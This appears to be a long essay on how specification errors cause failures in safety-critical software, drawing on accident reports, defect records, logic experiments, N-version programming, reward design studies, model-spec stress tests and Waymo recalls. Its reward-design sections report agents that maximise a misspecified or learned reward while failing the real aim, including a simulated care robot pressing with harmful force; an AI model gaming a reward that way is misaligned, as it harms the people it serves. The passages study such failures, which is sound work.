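Knowing an outcome makes it look more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical episodes and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did. Anyone who reads about the unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 also knows the outcome. The engineers saw the line of code that the report singles out among thousands of others, and they had a recorded reason for leaving it unprotected.

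One partial defence against hindsight is to ask what people had written down before the accident. Ariane 5's planned trajectory was documented, regulators had published guidance on single-event upsets well before L104, and the crosswind technique was company practice at Lufthansa. By this test those hazards were knowable, but only hindsight supports the claim that someone should have thought of spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The test cannot show how many other written warnings the same engineers had to weigh, most of which never led to anything.

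Accident reports are also a selected sample. Investigators write long reports about crashes, not about flights on which the same rule worked, so these reports can show that a type of error is possible but not how common it is. Finding a false assumption in each of six accidents does not show that false assumptions usually cause accidents, because designers make such assumptions in every system, and for the great majority, the situation that would break them never arises.

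Unusually, the Qantas 72 report supplies some of the missing comparison. The ATSB identified two other flights on which a unit of the same type failed in a similar way, and neither suffered an upset. The filter therefore handled two of the three known failures and stopped many of the spikes in the third. Across the whole fleet, there was one upset in 28 million flight hours, or about 36 per billion hours. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from about one upset in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion.

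Even this much information is missing for the other cases. Judging the A320's on-ground logic would require knowing how many landings there were in which it correctly kept the spoilers locked in the air, and how many wet, one-sided touchdowns ended safely. Judging Uber's software would require knowing how many people had crossed in front of its cars outside a crosswalk unharmed.

People also hide failures by coping with them. Crews had dealt with iced-over speed sensors on other flights before the loss of Air France 447 in 2009. The aircraft that became Lion Air 610 had flown the previous evening with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS had pushed its nose down then too. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely in Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and the mechanics who read it did not replace the sensor.

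## What defect records show about the source of errors

Engineers also log faults that never led to an accident. A defect record describes what testers or operators saw go wrong, what an analyst concluded and what somebody changed in response. Sets of these records cover hundreds of errors, so they can help show how often the fault lies in the specification and how often in the code, which accident reports leave open.

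The best-known view is that errors almost always lie in the specification. Leveson argues in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that software involved in accidents has almost always satisfied its specification, and that nearly all such accidents come from wrong or incomplete assumptions about the controlled system or from conditions the software did not handle. For example, a weapons management system that kept an aircraft level by balancing its load would release a bomb or an empty fuel tank even when the aircraft was upside down, and the object then dented the wing and rolled off. In another case, an F-16's computer obeyed a test pilot's command to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was on the runway.

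This pattern could arise even if programmers made far more coding errors than specification errors. Testers usually derive their tests from the requirements, so a test can expose code that departs from a requirement but will rarely expose a requirement that is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a project begins with 100 coding errors and 20 specification errors, and checking removes 98% of the coding errors and half of the specification errors. Two coding errors and ten specification errors then go into service, so specification errors rise from 17% of the total before checking to 83% afterwards. The share of errors that come from the specification therefore depends on when they are counted.

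### Errors caught in testing

Leveson cites work by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), probably an early version of Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. The study covers 387 software errors that engineers found on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing, when they ran the assembled parts together. Lutz counted an error as safety-related if its effects were potentially significant or catastrophic. 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo met this definition, or 54% of the total.

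Lutz traced each program fault back to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely. About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning that a function existed but did not meet the functional requirements. The rest were omitted operations (often checks that incoming data were reasonable), wrong values in a condition or limit, and faulty interactions with other components.

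The human mistakes behind the faults are consistent with Leveson's view, although the behavioural share alone seems to contradict it, since it describes software that did not meet its requirements. Apart from the interface faults, the main cause was that people had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases nobody had identified the requirement at all. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams, such as the systems engineers.

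Errors with milder consequences more often began in the design phase. Vague or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to be associated with safety-related faults in the software's functions. Wrong values in conditions and limits were also unusually likely to be safety-related, at 73%.

The study suggests that dangerous errors originate in requirements more often than harmless ones do. But it covers errors that testing caught before launch, on two spacecraft from one laboratory, whereas Leveson's claim is about accidents. A 1998 report by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin went further. It put the share of safety-critical failures due to requirements errors at over 90%, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore", as quoted in Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*. If Ladkin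 meant Lutz's study, its findings about errors caught in testing had come to be repeated as findings about failures in service.

### Errors that surfaced after launch

Lutz later worked with Inés Mikulski, also of JPL, on errors that testing had missed. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they analysed the 189 most critical problem reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators file such a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if nothing has broken.

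Engineers resolved most of the problems on the ground, by changing procedures, documents or ground software. In 44 cases they changed the flight software. Fifteen of these changes affected only the code, nine affected the design logic, and 11 introduced a new requirement. Two more repaired faulty patches, and the other seven were unclassified or special cases. Code and design fixes outnumbered new requirements by more than two to one, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Leveson's claim.

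The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the categories record what engineers changed, not why. The code-only fixes included an adjusted timeout and updated filters. If a timeout was too short for the real hardware, somebody had made a false assumption about the environment, even though the fix changed only one number in the code. Also, few of the reports describe anything like an accident.

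None of the 11 new requirements replaced an old one that was wrong. Seven dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, for instance, drifting debris temporarily interfered with the system that determined the spacecraft's position, and on another a message queue overflowed after both redundant units failed. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy. It is debatable whether a specification written before launch was in error for lacking a rule for a panel that later broke. Lutz and Mikulski doubted that better work on requirements could easily have prevented these anomalies, but they recommended more thorough analysis of hazards and contingencies.

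A wider count includes cases in which the software was right and people misunderstood it. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski found that 25 of the same 189 flight reports involved a newly discovered requirement or confusion about an existing one. So did 65 of 326 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it. In another case, a tester expected a unit that was switched off to reject commands, but the commands took effect when it restarted, as the specification required.

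Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, studied a larger set of rover reports. They traced 46 of the 218 reports that led to changes in flight software (21%) to missing or incomplete requirements, close to the 25% after launch. They also identified 26 reports that the project had closed without changing anything, although the same confusion might recur in flight. Designers rely on operators knowing what a command will do, so such a misunderstanding can make an environment assumption false even when the code and the written rules are correct.

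### Six decades of failures

Prokop's more recent survey, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers only incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss, a delay or a close call. It describes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 that NASA teams collected. Of these, 39 involved spacecraft or launch vehicles and eight involved aircraft. The rest involved missiles, medical machines and commercial systems.

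The teams judged that extra code could have averted 22 of the 55 incidents (40%), and classed ten (18%) as traditional programming errors. One incident is in both groups, which leaves 24 in neither. These include the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, where one piece of software supplied data in imperial units to another that required metric, and several incidents in which controllers sent a spacecraft a harmful command. Prokop's survey therefore supports part of Leveson's claim, that programming slips are a minority, but does not show that flawed requirements explain nearly all the other incidents.

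Prokop also classed nine incidents (16%) as "unknown-unknowns", which the project could not reasonably have discovered beforehand. These include the 737 MAX crashes, although Boeing had assessed a false activation of MCAS. They also include the 2012 crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 in Moscow, in which the landing logic did not register the touchdown, much as in the Warsaw crash 19 years earlier. A stricter judge might exclude both, leaving seven (13%).

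In 47 of the survey's 55 incidents the software produced wrong output, and in only eight did it stop or produce no output. A common safeguard, the watchdog timer, restarts a computer that has stopped responding but does nothing about one that responds on time with wrong values. The teams judged that a restart would have fixed four of the incidents, three of them among the eight without output. The fourth was a Patriot missile battery's failure to intercept a Scud in 1991, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's timing error grew the longer it ran, so a restart would have cleared it. In most of the other cases, a restarted computer would have repeated the error because it would have had the same rules and data.

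A second computer running identical software has the same weakness, as Ariane 501 showed. Prokop suggests a person who can take over, a separate monitor, a safe mode, or a backup with different software. Using a different programming language or operating system would add little, since neither caused any of the 55 incidents. The backup should start from different requirements and have its own tests, because two teams working from the same document are likely to omit whatever is missing from it. This recommendation follows from the large share of missing code, but Prokop left for later study which backup, if any, would have helped in each incident.

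### Errors in proved software

Formal verification allows a more direct test of the claim. A computer-checked proof that code meets its specification should rule out coding errors in the part it covers, so any remaining faults must lie elsewhere. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run across several connected computers) built with such proofs. They reviewed the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

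"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The other 11 were in the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, the files and the operating system. The proofs depended on false assumptions about how this unverified code behaved.

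How well the result fits Leveson's claim depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. All 11 of these bugs are false environment assumptions if the system is only the proved part, but many are ordinary programming mistakes if it includes the connecting code. The proofs evidently prevented errors in the part they covered, and the remaining bugs were at its boundary. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team had good reason to search hardest where no proof applied.

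### Who assigned the cause

Some of the differences between these studies come from how they classify errors. Johnson and Holloway compare two large collections of bug reports. Boris Beizer attributed 8% of more than 16,000 reports from US government projects to requirements. Otto Vinter, who built on Beizer's work, attributed 24% of more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded systems projects to requirements. Johnson and Holloway think it unlikely that the government projects were so much better at requirements. They point instead to the classification schemes, since Beizer's had several dozen categories and Vinter's had nine. They also cite a review by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which attributed 40% of incidents in industrial control systems to requirements.

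| Record | What it counts | Share attributed to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Beizer | Over 16,000 bug reports | 8% |
| Lutz and Mikulski, rover testing | 218 reports that changed flight software | 21% (missing or incomplete) |
| Vinter | Over 1,000 bug reports | 24% |
| Lutz and Mikulski, after launch | 44 critical reports that changed flight software | 25% (new requirements) |
| HSE | Incidents in industrial control systems | 40% |
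| Prokop | 55 serious incidents | 40% (missing code, a rough equivalent) |

None of the shares is close to "almost always". The two highest come from failures in service, as one would expect if testing removes coding errors more effectively than specification errors, but the definitions differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

Analysts can also classify the same event differently. Prokop lists Ariane 501 as a programming error, while Ladkin called it a requirements error. Both labels are defensible, because a programmer left a conversion unprotected and the project left the new trajectory out of the specification.

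Johnson and Holloway give a less famous example. In October 2002, a Boeing 717 had just left Launceston in Tasmania when its right engine's electronic controller cut off the fuel. The controller had two redundant channels, and both had failed. In one, flipped bits in an unused area of memory caused a check on the memory's contents to fail. In the other, solder joints had cracked as the circuit board heated and cooled. An analyst could blame a false assumption about the memory, the use of the same vulnerable resistors in both channels, or inadequate testing. The manufacturer changed both the software and the way the resistors were attached.

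Johnson and Holloway warn of the circular argument that engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so there must have been a failure to capture requirements. By that standard almost any failure is a requirements failure, which makes Leveson's claim true by definition.

Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report separately, then resolved their differences together. Prokop calls several of the judgements subjective, and the figures have changed between editions. An earlier edition covering 47 incidents, Prokop (2023), *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, gives the share due to missing code as 30% in its abstract and 36% in its results.

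Many errors are never recorded. Programmers correct most slips before formal testing begins, and other errors go unnoticed because the situations that would trigger them have not yet arisen. Even the survey of well-documented failures omits Warsaw and the Uber crash at Tempe. Specification errors are especially easy to miss in testing, because testers have no reason to report software that behaves as specified unless the behaviour looks odd. Bug reports may therefore understate the share of specification errors, although people tend to overestimate it in hindsight after an accident.

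Much of this evidence is also old. Voyager was launched in 1977, and two-thirds of Prokop's incidents date from before 2010. Programming tools now catch many coding errors automatically, which would raise the proportion of specification errors even if specifications were no worse than before. Prokop expects errors in configuration data to make up a larger share as engineers increasingly adapt software by changing its settings instead of rewriting it. Such errors caused nine of the 55 incidents. In one, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight in 2015, killing four people, because engine software parameters had gone missing during installation.

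## What experiments show about people who write and check specifications

Analysts who classify defect records have to judge afterwards whether a mistake lay in the specification, and they often disagree. In an experiment, the researcher sets the task and knows the right answer in advance. The researcher can also count the people who get it right, who don't appear in defect records. Experiments are less realistic, though, because the tasks are small, most participants are students or volunteers, and nobody's safety depends on the result.

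### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Many specifications describe an order of events. For example, a thrust reverser must stay locked until the aircraft has landed. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a series of steps and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. "Always x" means that x is true now and at every later step. "Eventually x" means that x is true now or at some later step, and "next x" means that x is true at the following step. "x until y" means that y is true at some step and x is true at every step before it. Software can check a design against an LTL formula or generate a robot's movements from one, but it works from the formula as written, even if the author meant something else.

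Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study misreadings of LTL after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions and answered one another's, which gave the team a stock of likely misunderstandings. The team then tested 57 students from the next year's course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods (the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems). In the last round, 11 more students reasoned aloud as they answered.

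Participants read formulas fairly well. When they translated LTL into English, 23% of answers were wrong among the 57 students, 15% among the researchers and 24% in the last group. When they translated English into LTL, as the author of a specification does, the error rates were 47%, 28% and 47%.

One question asked for a formula under which a red light is on at exactly one step, not necessarily the first. A researcher might write

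eventually (Red and next (always not Red)).

In words, there is a step at which the light is on and after which it stays off. Suppose the light is on at step 2, off at step 3, on again at step 4 and off from then on. Step 4 fits the description, so the formula is true, although the light was on twice. Whoever writes this seems to assume that "eventually" picks out the first step at which the light is on, when any step will do. A correct formula rules out earlier flashes:

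(not Red) until (Red and next (always not Red)).

Two of the formal methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake. If someone made it when writing a rule that a valve must open only once, a checking tool would approve a design that opened the valve five times.

The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". The formula "if Red, then next not Red" constrains only the first step, while "always (if Red, then next not Red)" constrains every step. An autopilot rule with this omission would apply only when the system started.

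Some of the errors came from the English wording. Several students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must first be off, which Greenman and colleagues accepted as a reasonable reading, though not the one they had intended. The 29 researchers who took part answered only two of the writing questions each, so the figure of 28% rests on 58 answers. No participant had a tool to display example sequences, which would probably have exposed some of the mistakes. Greenman and colleagues point out, however, that a tool finds no conflict when the formula and the system are both based on the same misunderstanding.

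### Checking a specification that somebody else wrote

Reviewers face a harder task than readers, because they must decide whether a rule is good enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 situations in a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. Each situation came with a specification for the blue team's movements, written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities and time intervals. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that met the specification would win, no plan could meet it, or blue could meet it and still lose.

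This is a small example of the relation E, S ⊢ R. The rules and layout of the game are the environment assumptions (E), the formula is the specification (S), and winning is the requirement (R).

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have averaged 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications but approved most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question required them to look for a losing one. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error in a safety review because it lets a bad specification into service, whereas rejecting a sound one wastes some time.

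Participants were less than a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate (the correlation was 0.28).

Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They preferred the English but were not measurably more accurate with it, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Greenman's study and found signs that its participants also had more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

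The game was new to all participants, and their training consisted of instructions and a few practice questions. Professional reviewers know the system they are checking and have some idea of how often its specifications are wrong. Participants earned money for correct answers but faced no penalty for approving a bad specification. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to the validation of real robots. Their study addressed the widespread claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

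### Mistakes that separate programmers share

An organisation can guard against individual error by asking several people to do the same job separately and comparing the results. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run together, and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

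John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. They compared the results with those of another program that earlier researchers had already tested on several million cases.

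The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of about 0.07%. If they had failed independently, about 126 cases of two or more failing together would be expected from their individual failure rates. There were 1,255, about ten times as many and far too many to be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

A majority vote still helped, as groups of three programs failed on about 40 cases in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. But given the individual programs' failure rates, groups of three would have failed on only about one case in a million if their failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

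The programmers had not copied from one another, and some who made the same mistakes were 3,000 miles apart. Some faults came from the mathematics of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers.

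Earlier use had already removed the ambiguities from Knight and Leveson's specification, so they did not blame it. Their result is about different people who read a good specification and misunderstand the same parts of the problem.

Several supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own earlier study, which used a 64-page specification and stricter rules, Avizienis and colleagues had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

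Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the critics had also used students, and that their own classroom programs had lower failure rates than those in any of the critics' studies that had published such figures. They argued that the longer specification was long because it dictated algorithms and variables, which reduced diversity. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA study had not measured how often that happened.

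A larger experiment led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, provided better evidence. It covered 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, used a development method close to the critics' own. One of the critics took part. The programs again failed together more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

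The reply is convincing on independence, the only thing the experiment set out to test. It leaves open whether professional methods affect the number of shared mistakes, because nobody had compared methods on the same problem. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one application, and their longest program had about 1,000 lines. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical test could establish independence at the failure rates that aviation requires.

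Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that, now that language models can write programs cheaply, people have started to generate many versions from one specification, which used to cost too much outside safety-critical work. The 1986 result gives them a reason to measure how often the versions fail together before they trust a vote among them.

### How a sensible-looking reward goes wrong

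A designer who writes a reward function chooses numbers rather than interpreting a formula. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, to write one. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid, with a bonus for the best results.

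The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

A designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct choice is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. One participant chose these values instead:

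| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1.0 |

The best state has the highest reward and the worst state the lowest, so each value looks reasonable. But an agent trained on these values earns the most reward by staying at the water and drinking forever, so it never eats.

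The reason is that an agent can earn less reward per step by going to eat than by staying at the water. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but seldom thirsty. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step. If it goes to eat and reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 0.3 on each of nine steps, about 1.0 on each of the ten or so steps before thirst arrives, and −1.0 on each of nine steps back to the water. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, which is less than it earns by staying at the water. Most trips are worse, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back unfed.

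The positive reward for "hungry, not thirsty" causes the problem because the agent can collect it indefinitely. The participant meant it to encourage the agent to drink before eating. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although training maximises the total.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best behaviour under the reward did worse on the real aim. Most of these rewards worked in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when they were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only with food and water close together would have seen nothing wrong. The layout changed with each training run, so participants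 could in principle have discovered the problem within the hour.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfitted the reward, meaning they tuned it to one learning algorithm or its settings and made it worse for others. That is 15 of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. One of them tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps, but submitted one with which the same algorithm did so for about 1,000.

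That measure is loose, because a participant who discarded a reward that was better under some standard algorithm may simply have chosen poorly at the end of a hurried hour. The computer experiments in the same paper are firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with the discount factor at 0.99 and again at 0.8, and the two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). A reward that works well in one project may therefore fail in another that has the same task but slightly different settings.

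The grid is a toy problem with four numbers to set and a known right answer. Real reward functions have many more terms, and often nobody can write down the true aim to compare them with. But the difficulty did not come from the size of the problem, and a larger one would give people more ways to make the same mistake.

### Feedback for reward designers

Two experiments tested ways to help designers notice such mistakes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 watched 15 pairs of video clips, learned which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and could see the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward's ranking of the clips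 agreed with the expert's.

Agents trained on the rewards of those six people landed on the pad in 63% of trials, against 20% for the other five. The group with the score also reported a lower workload. But the samples are tiny, and the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. With five people averaging 20%, an error that large is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, so one more person succeeding would have doubled the group's average. The result just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.042, one-sided), and the expert was one of the researchers. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

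A score of this kind covers only the clips that somebody has chosen. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method for choosing new driving scenes. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few scenes. The software treats this reward as evidence of what the designer wants and works out which other rewards would fit those scenes equally well. It then looks for a new scene in which the designer's answer would narrow down these possibilities the most. Often the current reward produces bad driving in that scene, and the designer revises the reward after seeing it.

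He and Dragan tried the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. In scenes the designers had not seen, rewards from the new method led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed with random scenes or the most crowded ones. The useful scenes did not always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

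Because nobody knew the ideal reward, the researchers had to judge the designs by seven violations they had defined themselves. The method also searches only scenes its simulator can produce, with cars at constant speed and stationary obstacles in various places. It can show designers an arrangement of cars they had not considered, but it could not have produced a scene with a pedestrian.

Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports that the rewards they write typically far surpass those written by people. But higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. In tests where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 trained behaviours earned more than 75% of the available score, and the only raters, two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well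 at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The scores in these tests came from a benchmark's own reward function, so the specification error was still present after automation, now in that function.

A reward learned from examples of human judgement can fail in a similar way. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that such a reward can be accurate on average over its data and still lead to very poor behaviour, because training the system to maximise it steers the system towards cases the data hardly cover.

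### Conflicts in written instructions for language models

Some developers publish the rules they train their language models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the Model Spec for conflicts and gaps by generating requests that set one reasonable value against another (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*). In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A model can't both follow this instruction and be honest about the uncertainty. An autopilot faces the same kind of conflict when the aircraft loses engine power and it can't maintain both altitude and speed.

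The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests based on them. They collected answers to more than 300,000 of these requests from 12 models made by four companies. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

Models trained on the same clear rules should behave alike, so disagreement between them may show where the rules are unclear. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. When the researchers read such cases, they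 found principles that contradicted each other and wording open to several interpretations.

The judges had trouble with the document too. Any two of them agreed on about 70% of verdicts, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed partly because they read the same principle differently.

The researchers built the requests to force a conflict, so the 70,000 cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet one. The five models also differ in size and training, which could make them disagree even under perfect rules. When all five fail, a compliant answer may exist that was too hard for them to find. The study is good evidence that the document contained conflicts and gaps, but weaker evidence of how many.

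Two papers use the approach to repair specifications. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to search model specifications for inconsistencies. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes software that helps correct written rules for classifying conversations. When models disagree about a conversation, the software traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models have to come from different companies, since models from one family share biases and may agree on the same misreading. For the same reason, agreement between Knight and Leveson's programmers did not prove that they were correct.

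### From volunteers to certified engineering teams

None of these experiments tested the people who write flight control specifications under a certification process. Those teams have months instead of an hour, tools that simulate the system, years of experience with similar aircraft, and colleagues whose job is to find faults in their work. The experiments measured error rates for first attempts by individuals, mostly working without help, and there is no sound way to convert those into an error rate for an approved specification.

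On the other hand, the tasks were small, which makes the experiments likely to understate the difficulty of real specification. Greenman's participants wrote one-line formulas, and Booth's set four numbers. A real specification runs to hundreds of pages, and its rules interact. People who cannot reliably write one short formula will not find it easier when that formula must be consistent with a thousand others.

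Experience reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In Greenman's study, the researchers who took part made fewer mistakes than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. In Siu's experiment, people who knew formal methods scored higher but were no better at telling when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier studies of computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, in which years of practice predicted accuracy better than the type of training. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other participants' programs.

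Documents by professionals contain similar errors. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines the standards for 5G mobile networks and for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Expert committees write such standards, and many companies build equipment from them. The paper describes missing and ambiguous behaviour as a structural blind spot in documents that combine formal syntax with ordinary prose. In Lutz's spacecraft records, professional engineers had often not recognised or understood a requirement. The same kinds of mistake appear in the experiments and the records, so those kinds probably carry over to professional work even though the percentages do not.

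Review is the main thing a certified team adds, so much depends on how well it works. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers misses 30% of specification errors. If they miss them independently, only 2.7% get past all three. Now suppose that 20% of the errors rest on a misunderstanding all three share, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 20% of the errors now get past all three, and a fourth reviewer with the same background would catch almost none of those. Siu's results also suggest that reviewers lean towards approval. Researchers could measure both effects by planting known errors in a real specification and giving it to working teams with their usual tools and time.

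## What the record of driverless taxis shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has professional teams who write, test and revise its specifications before thousands of cars run the same software in public traffic. Its record shows what errors remain after specialists have checked their own work, which short experiments with volunteers cannot show. The company issued at least eight recalls from early 2024 to November 2026. Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall*, quoting TechCrunch, counts the June 2026 recall as the sixth, and two more followed in November. The later recalls mostly concern familiar things such as school buses, roadworks and police officers.

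In the United States a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The resulting recall rarely takes a Waymo car off the road, because the company owns the whole fleet and can change the software remotely, often before it files the recall. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a release of 7 November 2024, about six months earlier. These reports are the best public evidence of why the cars misbehaved, but Waymo supplies the text.

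### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and must stay stopped until the bus driver switches the signals off. Waymo's software had a rule for this, and another against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two rules came into conflict. They caused no known trouble together until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

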